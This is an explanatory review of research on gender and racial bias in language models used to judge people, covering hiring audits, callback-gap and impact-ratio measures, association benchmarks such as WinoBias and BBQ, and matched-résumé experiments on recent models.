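# Demographic and occupational bias in language model judgements, from hiring decisions to poisoned knowledge sources

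## What bias means when a language model judges people

Demographic bias in a language model's judgements means that the model's assessment of a person depends on that person's gender, race or other group membership. Occupational bias is a tendency to link groups to kinds of work, such as women to nursing or men to engineering. Both matter wherever an organisation asks a model to judge people. Much of the research is about hiring, because a model can screen résumés, rank candidates, suggest salaries and write assessments. Researchers use the word "bias" for several different findings, and some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from measuring different things.

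### From training text to a hiring score

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text before it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also patterns in how people are described. If most writers in the training text call a nurse "she", the model gives "she" a higher probability in a sentence about a nurse. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps to the norms they have chosen. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that post-training is key to avoiding the overtly discriminatory output that models often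 give without it, but that it may also leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

Developers trained earlier hiring software to predict people's ratings of applicants, using applications that people had already rated. A language model can score applicants without those past ratings, given only a description of the task. Gaebler and colleagues built a simple system of this kind and ran it on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each applicant, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They asked it for a short prose summary, scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). An employer then only has to pick a cut-off for the recommendation, such as 4, and interview everyone at or above it.

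Some systems bring in other material before the model answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A system can use embeddings to compare a job advertisement with thousands of résumés and pick out the nearest ones. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the uses that researchers have already tested for bias. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents related to a question, often by comparing embeddings, and the model then answers using those documents. A RAG system can also fetch from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked triples of the form (thing, relation, thing), such as (nurse, works in, hospital). In all these systems, material from outside the training data enters the judgement and can bring bias with it,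 by accident or because somebody planted it.

### Association, treatment and outcome

A stereotyped association is a link in the model between a group and a trait or an occupation. Researchers can measure it without an applicant, for instance by checking which pronoun the model uses in a sentence about a surgeon.

Different treatment of identical candidates is a property of decisions. To measure it, an investigator takes one application, changes only the identity cues (anything that signals a group, such as a name, pronoun, college or club), and compares the results. Economists call this test a correspondence experiment or correspondence audit, and a plainer name is a matched-résumé experiment. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every teaching application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. To check that the cues worked, they asked the models for the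 race and gender of each invented candidate, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

Unequal outcomes are differences in selection rates among the real people who apply. In the Texas pool, 67% of the applicants were women, 45% were Black and 39% were White. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only a score of 5 as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With the cut-off at 4, White applicants passed more often, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. At 3, pass rates were similar across all groups. The estimates are imprecise, but the same scores can favour different groups depending on the employer's cut-off. Pass rates also don't show why groups differ. The model may have responded to race, or the applicants in one group may have had stronger records. The researchers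 ran their matched-résumé experiment to separate these explanations.

Each finding can occur without the others. A model may well complete sentences about nurses with "she" and still give the same score to a male and a female applicant for a nursing post. It may also show no bias when asked directly about stereotypes but show bias in use. Keita and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2025) in which models that did well on explicit bias tests showed stereotype biases when they compared two candidates. If a system removes names, pronouns and other clear identity cues before scoring, both versions of any matched application get the same score, so a matched-résumé experiment would detect no bias. But if the system rewards an unbroken work history and women in the real pool have more career breaks, they still pass less often. Conversely, a model might mark down identical applications from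 women while the women who actually apply are better qualified, and the two effects could cancel in the pass rates.

US employment law draws a similar line between treatment and outcome. Disparate treatment means treating people differently according to a protected characteristic, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group more than others even though it never mentions the characteristic. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) compares two 2019 cases from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. The EEOC alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain whose employees had told a man that the company did not consider men for sales posts. It also sued a trucking company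 over a physical abilities test that it said had a disparate impact on women.

A matched-résumé experiment is relevant to disparate treatment, and selection rates among real applicants are relevant to disparate impact. A stereotyped association does not correspond directly to either legal category, because the law deals with what happens to applicants. Kline and colleagues count a difference in treatment whether it comes from dislike of a group or from a belief that the group is less productive on average. They note that courts can infer a discriminatory motive from the difference itself, but they are more doubtful that the experiment's statistics alone would win a lawsuit. They also warn that an employer may show no difference in the experiment yet discriminate at a later stage, or only among applicants stronger or weaker than the invented ones. The same caution applies to a model that passes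 a test with one set of résumés.

### Callback gap and impact ratio

Two numbers summarise most of the evidence on decisions. The callback gap is the callback rate of White candidates minus that of Black candidates, or that of male candidates minus that of female candidates, in percentage points. A positive gap favours White or male candidates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so 1 means parity and lower values mean a larger disadvantage. New York City's required audits of hiring tools centre on this ratio. Gaebler and colleagues write that, under the EEOC's "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a ratio of 80% or lower is a particular cause for concern.

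Suppose an employer calls back 30% of White applicants and 24% of Black applicants. The callback gap is 6 points and the impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80, exactly on the four-fifths line. A second employer, with far more applicants for each post, calls back 3% and 2%. The gap is only 1 point, but the ratio is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, well below the line. The first employer looks worse by the gap but better by the ratio.

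Both numbers are correct. The gap counts callbacks lost per hundred applications, six at the first employer and one at the second. The ratio compares the two groups' chances of a callback, and at the second employer a Black applicant's chance is two thirds of a White applicant's. However, the ratio changes depending on whether one counts callbacks or rejections. The second employer rejects 97% of White applicants and 98% of Black applicants, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.99. The callback ratio is also unstable when callbacks are rare. With a hundred applicants in each group, one more callback for a Black applicant would move the second employer's ratio from 0.67 to 1.00. The gap has a limitation too, because it can only be small when a screener accepts or rejects nearly everyone.

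The choice of measure matters more when overall callback rates differ widely. When Kline and colleagues compared large US employers, the racial differences in percentage points correlated at 0.89 with the differences in log odds and at 0.81 with the differences in log proportions, after correction for sampling noise. The employers that looked worst by one measure mostly looked worst by the others. The researchers left out five firms with callback rates below 3%, where odds and ratios are unreliable. The conflict between measures is more serious across experiments with very different base rates, such as the two best-known studies of human employers.

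### What human employers do

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés in answer to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name, so that qualifications could not, on average, explain a difference in callbacks. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send around 15. A better résumé also increased callbacks more for White names than for African-American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names,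 and the racial gap looked similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes.

Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the design on a far larger scale. Beginning in 2019, they sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, aiming for 125 jobs at each firm, each in a different county. Each job normally received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively White and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

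Later papers quote the resulting gap as either 2.1 or 1.6 points, but only 2.1 is the experiment's average effect. The raw difference, calculated from unrounded callback rates, is 2.0 points. It rises to 2.1, or 9% of the callback rate for Black names, when Kline and colleagues adjust for region, the wave of the experiment and the other randomised details of the applications. Keita and colleagues quote this figure correctly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 and describes it as the gap that remains after conditioning on employer and occupation together. Kline and colleagues' article contains no such estimate. Its nearest equivalent, an analysis that separates the influence of firms from that of job titles, still has a mean gap of 2.0 points. This is unsurprising because nearly every job received equal numbers of White and Black names, so differences between employers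 or occupations could hardly distort the gap.

The article's other figures close to 1.6 measure different things. One is the White–Black difference in callback rates for a reference applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no club or pronouns listed. For an otherwise identical woman, the difference is about 3.0 points, because a female name slightly raised the callback rate of White applicants and slightly lowered that of Black applicants. Another, 1.64, is the average across firms in an alternative statistical model of how discrimination varies between them. The mix-up affects a comparison by Gao and colleagues, who audit language models with the same method. They describe one older model's gap of 2.12 points as larger than the human gap, but it is about the same as the correct human figure.

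The table compares the two field experiments with the invented employers. Gao and colleagues give Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap as about 3.2 percentage points over a base callback rate of 6.5%, which implies a rate of about 9.7% for White names.

| Case | White callback rate | Black callback rate | Callback gap | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented employer | 30% | 24% | 6 points | 0.80 |
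| Second invented employer | 3% | 2% | 1 point | 0.67 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | about 9.7% | about 6.5% | about 3.2 points | about 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues, unadjusted | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.0 points | 0.92 |

The newer gap is about two thirds of the older one in percentage points. The ratio of callback rates was far below four fifths in the older study and is comfortably above it in the newer one. Much of that change comes from a callback rate almost three times as high, so the ratios alone don't show that discrimination had nearly vanished. Very large employers may also discriminate less than the smaller ones in earlier samples. Two studies from between these dates, which Kline and colleagues cite for comparison, found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points, equal to 17% and 23% of the Black callback rate. A 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues found that White applicants in recent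 US experiments typically received 36% more callbacks.

Averages can also hide differences between firms. Kline and colleagues applied many times to each firm, so they could compare firms, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the callbacks lost to Black applicants. Men and women received callbacks at almost identical rates overall, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms, with some favouring men and others women. In apparel stores, male names had an estimated disadvantage of 6.1 points. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later graded and named 97 of the employers. Firms with the worst grade favoured White applicants by an estimated 24%, and firms with the best grade by 3%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's brief of the same title (2024).

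These experiments are the usual human benchmark for language models, but they cover only employers' first contact with applicants, and the larger one covers only entry-level work. The newer one may not measure purely human judgement either, because 83 of its 108 firms took applications through a third-party hiring platform, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps differed little between platforms, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. They report that platforms account for 0.1% of the variation between firms, but the decimal point seems to be misplaced. Their own standard deviations, 0.0059 for platforms and 0.0185 for firms, give about 10%, which is still modest. However, this comparison would not detect a bias common to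 all the platforms.

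## Tests of which groups models link to which occupations

Researchers measured stereotyped associations in language software years before models could score job applicants. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two ways to measure such an association: the similarity between two words' embeddings, and the probability that the words occur together. Newer tests ask the model questions and count its answers, so they also work on models whose developers keep the internal numbers private.

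### Similarity between words

The early tests used embeddings of single words, in which words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. If one pictures each list as an arrow, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

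Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, took a word embedding built from Google News articles and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". They then measured how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were among the occupations furthest towards "she", while "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were among those furthest towards "he".

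*Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared such scores with employment figures. For example, "nurse" might have an average cosine of 0.45 with a set of female words, such as "she" and "woman", and 0.30 with the matching male words. Dividing the difference, 0.15, by the standard deviation of all those cosines puts different occupations on a common scale. Across 50 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics, so differences in that share account for about four fifths of the variation in the scores.

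This close fit makes the result harder to interpret as a fault, because an embedding that places "nurse" near "she" reflects a fact about the labour market. The fact becomes a problem when a system applies it to an individual, for instance by ranking a man's résumé lower for a nursing post because its words lie further from "nurse". Some associations, however, did not reflect facts of this kind. Using the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, Caliskan and colleagues found that the White names lay closer to pleasant words than the African-American names did.

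### Pronouns and job titles

Pronoun tests check whether such associations affect how a system interprets a sentence. In "The engineer thanked the receptionist because he had found the lost file," the receptionist found the file, whichever pronoun is used. A system that relies on stereotypes may wrongly pick the engineer when the pronoun is "he" but correctly pick the receptionist when it is "she".

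Zhao and colleagues (2018) built a test called WinoBias from 3,160 sentences of this kind, using 40 occupations sorted by their gender balance in the US workforce. The three systems they tested resolved pronouns better when the right answer fitted the stereotype, by an average of 21.1 points in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100. Unlike an embedding score, a wrong answer on this test is clearly an error, because the sentence contains enough information to find the right one.

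*Gender Bias and Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four language models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. It reports that the models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that stereotypically matched the pronoun. Their choices matched people's beliefs about who does which job more closely than they matched official job statistics, and exaggerated those beliefs. The models did not account for the ambiguity in 95% of the test items, but identified it when the researchers pointed them to it.

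### Questions with a "cannot be determined" option

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, mainly tests how models answer ambiguous questions. An invented example is "A man and a woman from the finance team met a client. Who was bad with numbers?" The model can choose the man, the woman or "cannot be determined". Only the last is correct, and choosing the woman counts as a stereotyped answer. A disambiguated version adds "The woman corrected the budget, but the man could not follow it", which makes the man the correct answer. BBQ also reverses the question ("Who was good with numbers?"), so that a model that always names the woman doesn't appear biased against women.

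Parrish and colleagues compute a bias score from the answers that name a person. They take the share of those answers that fit the stereotype, double it and subtract 1. The result is 1 if all of them fit the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, they multiply the result by the error rate. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 ambiguous questions correctly and names a person in the other ten, and eight of those ten answers fit the stereotype. Its bias score is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6%. Its stereotyped-answer rate, the share of all questions answered in line with a stereotype, is 8%.

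A model can get a low bias score because its errors cancel out. Shin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"*, ran five models on BBQ questions about age, race, religion, class and sexual orientation. They measured how much the models chose groups without grounds separately from whether those choices favoured particular groups overall. The smallest Llama 2 model made unjustified choices very often but spread them fairly evenly across groups. Such guesses are still a poor basis for decisions about a person. GPT-3.5 made unjustified choices less often but favoured some groups more consistently. GPT-4 did best on both measures.

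StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), gives a model a text about gender, profession, race or religion, with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete or continue it. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal score is 50. Researchers also use both benchmarks to measure how far an attack pushes a model towards stereotyped answers.

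### BBQ scores of 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes pre-release tests, gives BBQ results for four Anthropic models.

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
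| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |

The ambiguous questions barely separate these models any more. Three of the four make almost no errors, and GPT-4 had already reached 98% in earlier tests. Only Sonnet 5 makes enough errors to analyse. If Anthropic uses the original formula, Sonnet 5's bias score of 0.55% and error rate of 1.4% mean that about seven in ten of its errors fitted the stereotype, which is a considerable lean but affects very few answers.

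Disambiguated accuracy still varies by 17.5 points, but it mainly shows whether a model uses the information it is given. According to Anthropic, the slightly negative scores mean that a model is marginally more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. In the invented item, such a model would be slightly less likely to name the woman as bad with numbers, even after reading that she was. This looks like a side effect of training models not to stereotype, and a benchmark that scored only the ambiguous half would miss it.

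Other published figures are hard to compare with these. UK Government BEIS's *BBQ*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, reports 76.6% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini in July 2025, without separating the ambiguous questions from the disambiguated ones. The bias section of OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 uses a different test, in which a user gives a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. This measures how a model treats its users, which may have little to do with how it judges somebody else's application.

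### Associations that appear when the test is indirect

A model with a nearly perfect BBQ score may have no stereotyped associations, or it may have learned to avoid expressing them when a question invites it to. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They started with GPT-4, which did well on explicit tests. It scored 98% on ambiguous BBQ questions, wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment, and treated them almost the same across 70 yes-or-no decision questions.

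The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. People who associate a group with unpleasant things tend to sort faster when the group and unpleasant words share a key. For language models, Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with written choices. A prompt gives the model two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them stereotypically linked to each. The model has to write one of the two names after every word. The score is

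bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

Here a and b are the two names, A and B are the sets of words stereotypically linked to a and b respectively, and N(a, A) is the number of words from set A that the model paired with name a. A score of 1 means every pairing followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every pairing went against it.

In one answer, GPT-4 divided seven humanities subjects and seven sciences between "girl" and "boy". It paired "girl" with five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 being "250% more likely" to associate science with boys than with girls, but five is 2.5 times two, or 150% more. In another answer, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words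 with "black", for the maximum score of 1.

The full experiment tested eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from tests on people: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that included age. They used 33,600 prompts, 200 for each model and stereotype, and varied the wording and order. On average, the models showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The bias was largest for race, followed by gender, health and religion. The models tended to pair women with home, the humanities and words for powerlessness, and all eight linked science with boys. For sexual orientation, the bias was in the opposite direction, in favour of gay people. The larger models generally showed stronger associations than the smallest ones.

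The race results are harder to interpret than the gender results because the strongest ones came from the word "black", which English also uses for mourning, bad moods and illegal markets. Bai and colleagues found a smaller bias with African and Arab names, and none with Asian and Hispanic names. Some of the effect may therefore come from the word's other meanings rather than from race. The results for names are more relevant to hiring, since a résumé usually signals race through a name.

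The method still finds associations in somewhat newer models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied it to seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked about it explicitly, but in the indirect test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both languages. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the results don't show whether the newest models, which have near-perfect BBQ scores, make similar associations.

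What the pairings measure is also uncertain. The prompt offers two names and a list that divides along a stereotype, with no other basis for sorting, so a model may complete the obvious pattern as a person would complete a puzzle. The 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, called the measure "LLM Implicit Bias", while the published article calls it the "LLM Word Association Test". The second name fits better, since Bai and colleagues warn against comparing its scores directly with human ones and make no claim about conscious or unconscious states.

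Models can sometimes identify bias in their own answers. GPT-4 largely failed to do so when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its responses. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), which tests its title as a follow-up prompt, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings. The two results involve different prompts, and perhaps different versions of the model. They suggest that a model can have the information needed to recognise a stereotype and still follow it in its first answer.

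### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues paired each association test with a decision task to see whether the association affects decisions such as who gets which job. In one task, the model writes short profiles of a White and a Black candidate, then recommends one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. In another, it invents a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. A decision that disadvantages the marginalised group counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, so an unbiased model should average 0.5.

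The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. If each answer was scored 0 or 1, the published test statistic implies that about 61% of the decisions went against the marginalised group. The strongest racial effects were in hiring. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and candidates with White names for higher-status ones. The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the association tasks.

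Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both tasks in one prompt, one after the other, to test whether associations predicted decisions. Each increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1 to 3.4. The article calls this an increase in the "chance", but 2.68 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If decisions were evenly split at an association score of 0, they would go against the marginalised group about 73% of the time at a score of 1. At 0.43, the score of GPT-4's answer about school subjects, the figure would be about 60%.

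Two features of the design could make this link look stronger than it would be in a real hiring system. GPT-4's own word pairings were still in its context when it made the decision, and a model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may continue in the same way. The decision also closely mirrors the association test, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how well it represents real use. Unlike in a matched-résumé experiment, the model also writes the candidates' profiles itself. If it gives Ben a background in business and Julia one in event planning, its choice of workshop follows from the profiles. This is still bias, but it arises when the model invents the people, so it might not appear when an employer supplies finished résumés.

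GPT-4 discriminated less when it considered one person and answered yes or no than when it compared people. It approved nearly all favourable assignments, with average rates of 0.97 for members of marginalised groups and 0.93 for others. However, it approved unfavourable assignments more often for members of marginalised groups, at an average rate of 0.85 compared with 0.59 for others. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute to the stronger bias in comparisons, because developers often train models on people's choices between two answers.

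Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) found no reliable correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in the systems built on them. Cao and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for newer models whose embeddings depend on context. Bai and colleagues reply that such comparisons often used different content to measure the two kinds of bias, which could hide a real relationship. When they matched the tasks, they found a relationship, and word pairings predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings did. However, they had no access to GPT-4's own embeddings, so they used embeddings from separate OpenAI models. Word pairings were also the better predictor in a further check on Llama 3 8B, whose own embeddings they could access.

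The two measures still disagree in some of their own results. Asian and Hispanic names produced no association bias, yet candidates with those names were more likely to be recommended for lower-status jobs. For Buddhism and body weight, the associations were biased but the decisions showed no significant bias. Checking only the associations would therefore have mispredicted the decisions in all four cases.

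Tests with realistic résumés further weaken the evidence that stereotypes carry over into hiring decisions. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had five models score and rank real résumés after adding signs of race or gender. In rankings of one man and one woman, the average positions imply that GPT-4o-mini put the woman first 75% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first 89% of the time. The paired résumés came from different originals, so their quality may also have differed. Even so, the models disagreed about which gender to favour, whereas all eight models in Bai and colleagues' experiment linked boys with science, so a shared stereotype does not determine which gender a model favours in hiring.

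### What the benchmarks assume

Another objection is that many bias tests never explain what they measure or why it is harmful. In *Language (Technology) Is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent and that their measurements often did not fit those motivations. They asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way and to whom. In a follow-up, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), they examined items in four benchmarks, including StereoSet and WinoBias. In many items, it was unclear which stereotype was expressed, or the two sentences being compared differed in more than the group they mentioned. A model's preference between such sentences could reflect grammar or common sense.

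Choosing which stereotypes to test also involves an assumption. Shin and colleagues object that most question-based tests use a fixed set of stereotypes, mainly from English-speaking cultures, and ignore that people in different groups see each other differently. They instead ask the model to answer as a member of a given group, but they still took their questions from BBQ. A model could do well on these questions and still disadvantage applicants through a stereotype that is common in India or Brazil but missing from the test.

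Defenders of association tests can answer part of this criticism by specifying which harm they mean. Blodgett and colleagues (2020) distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, in which it depicts a group in a demeaning way or fails to recognise it. A model that writes every engineer in a careers brochure as a man does representational harm even if it never processes a job application. An association test measures something close to that harm, but it can only suggest where to look for bias in hiring decisions.

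Bai and colleagues defend their test as a first indicator of a problem, since nobody can list every decision a model might make. They also argue that a score of zero is not necessarily the right target, because a model with no representation of race might be unable to recognise a racial stereotype when asked to find one.

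## Matched-résumé experiments on who is called back

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues repeated Kline and colleagues' field experiment with fourteen language models in place of the employers. They report that the only model from 2023 favoured White and male candidates, while the later ones favoured Black and female candidates or showed no clear preference. Other experiments support the finding about later models, but most conflict with the finding about the earlier one.

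### One-word decisions on 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues started with 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs, sampled to match the mix of large employers in the field experiment. For each posting, they generated four pairs of invented candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. One posting dropped out because of missing data, which left 6,006 postings and 24,024 pairs.

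Each model saw one candidate at a time. The prompt told it to act as a hiring manager and gave the employer, job title, location, posting date and the candidate's profile. The model had to answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. They didn't include the text of the job advertisement, so the models had less information than a real screening system would. To test for gender bias, they compared male and female names of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models.

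### Why only discordant pairs count

GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model, accepted 91% of the candidates. In 22,628 pairs it gave both candidates the same answer. Of the other 1,396 pairs, the discordant ones, 953 favoured the White name and 443 favoured the Black name. The callback gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

A pair of résumés that gets the same answer doesn't change the difference in callbacks between the groups, because two acceptances add one callback to each group and two rejections add none.

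McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance among the discordant pairs. If race made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, like the toss of a fair coin. With b pairs favouring the White name and c favouring the Black name, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time. A fair coin tossed 1,396 times would land heads about 698 times, usually give or take 40, while GPT-3.5's decisions correspond to 953 heads.

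The basic test treats all the pairs as independent, although four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times from random samples of whole postings. This gave a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on treating the pairs as independent.

Despite the very large test statistic, the two names received different decisions in only 5.8% of the pairs, and about a third of those decisions favoured the Black candidate. Because GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everyone, the ratio of Black to White acceptance rates is about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. The relative gap is larger for rejections. If 91% is the average acceptance rate for the two groups, GPT-3.5 rejected about 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black name made rejection roughly a quarter more likely.

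### Results for the later models

The table sorts the fourteen models by race gap. Positive gaps favour White or male candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The acceptance rates and discordant pairs come from the race experiment.

| Model | Candidates accepted | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
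| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
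| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

All thirteen later models had a race gap below zero. Seven of these gaps remained significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast lost significance after it, and the other four were indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender experiment favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku did so most strongly, favouring the woman in 3,926 discordant pairs and the man in 1,137.

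A gap near zero doesn't show that a model ignored the names. GPT-5.4-mini had more discordant pairs, in which only one of the two candidates was accepted, than GPT-3.5, but they split almost evenly between races. GPT-oss-120b accepted so few candidates that about six in ten of the pairs where it accepted anyone were discordant. Because the résumés are matched, the rejected applicant in a discordant pair lost the interview for some reason other than qualifications, even if the losses balance out between races.

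Some of these split decisions may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. When Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) removed the names from matched applications in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the two prompts in each pair were identical, yet the scores differed in 17% of cases. Gao and colleagues didn't submit identical profiles twice, so their results can't show how many of the split decisions are due to the names. Random noise would affect both groups equally, so it cannot explain a gap as lopsided as GPT-3.5's.

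GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race experiment but 45% in the gender experiment, even though the prompt was the same and the profiles were similar. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and until someone does, the model's near-zero race gap is weak evidence about racial bias.

### Support for the pattern in later models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found racial bias in the same direction using a different method. Törnberg inserted names into 211 short biographies and had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. When asked whether the person was hireable, all 19 models answered yes more often for Black names than for White ones, by an average of 3.1 points. For Arab names the difference was 7.6 points.

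On gender, *Fragile preferences* reports that some studies found little bias and others found a preference for men, while more recent evaluations tend to find a preference for women. This is consistent with a change over time, but the studies also differ in design.

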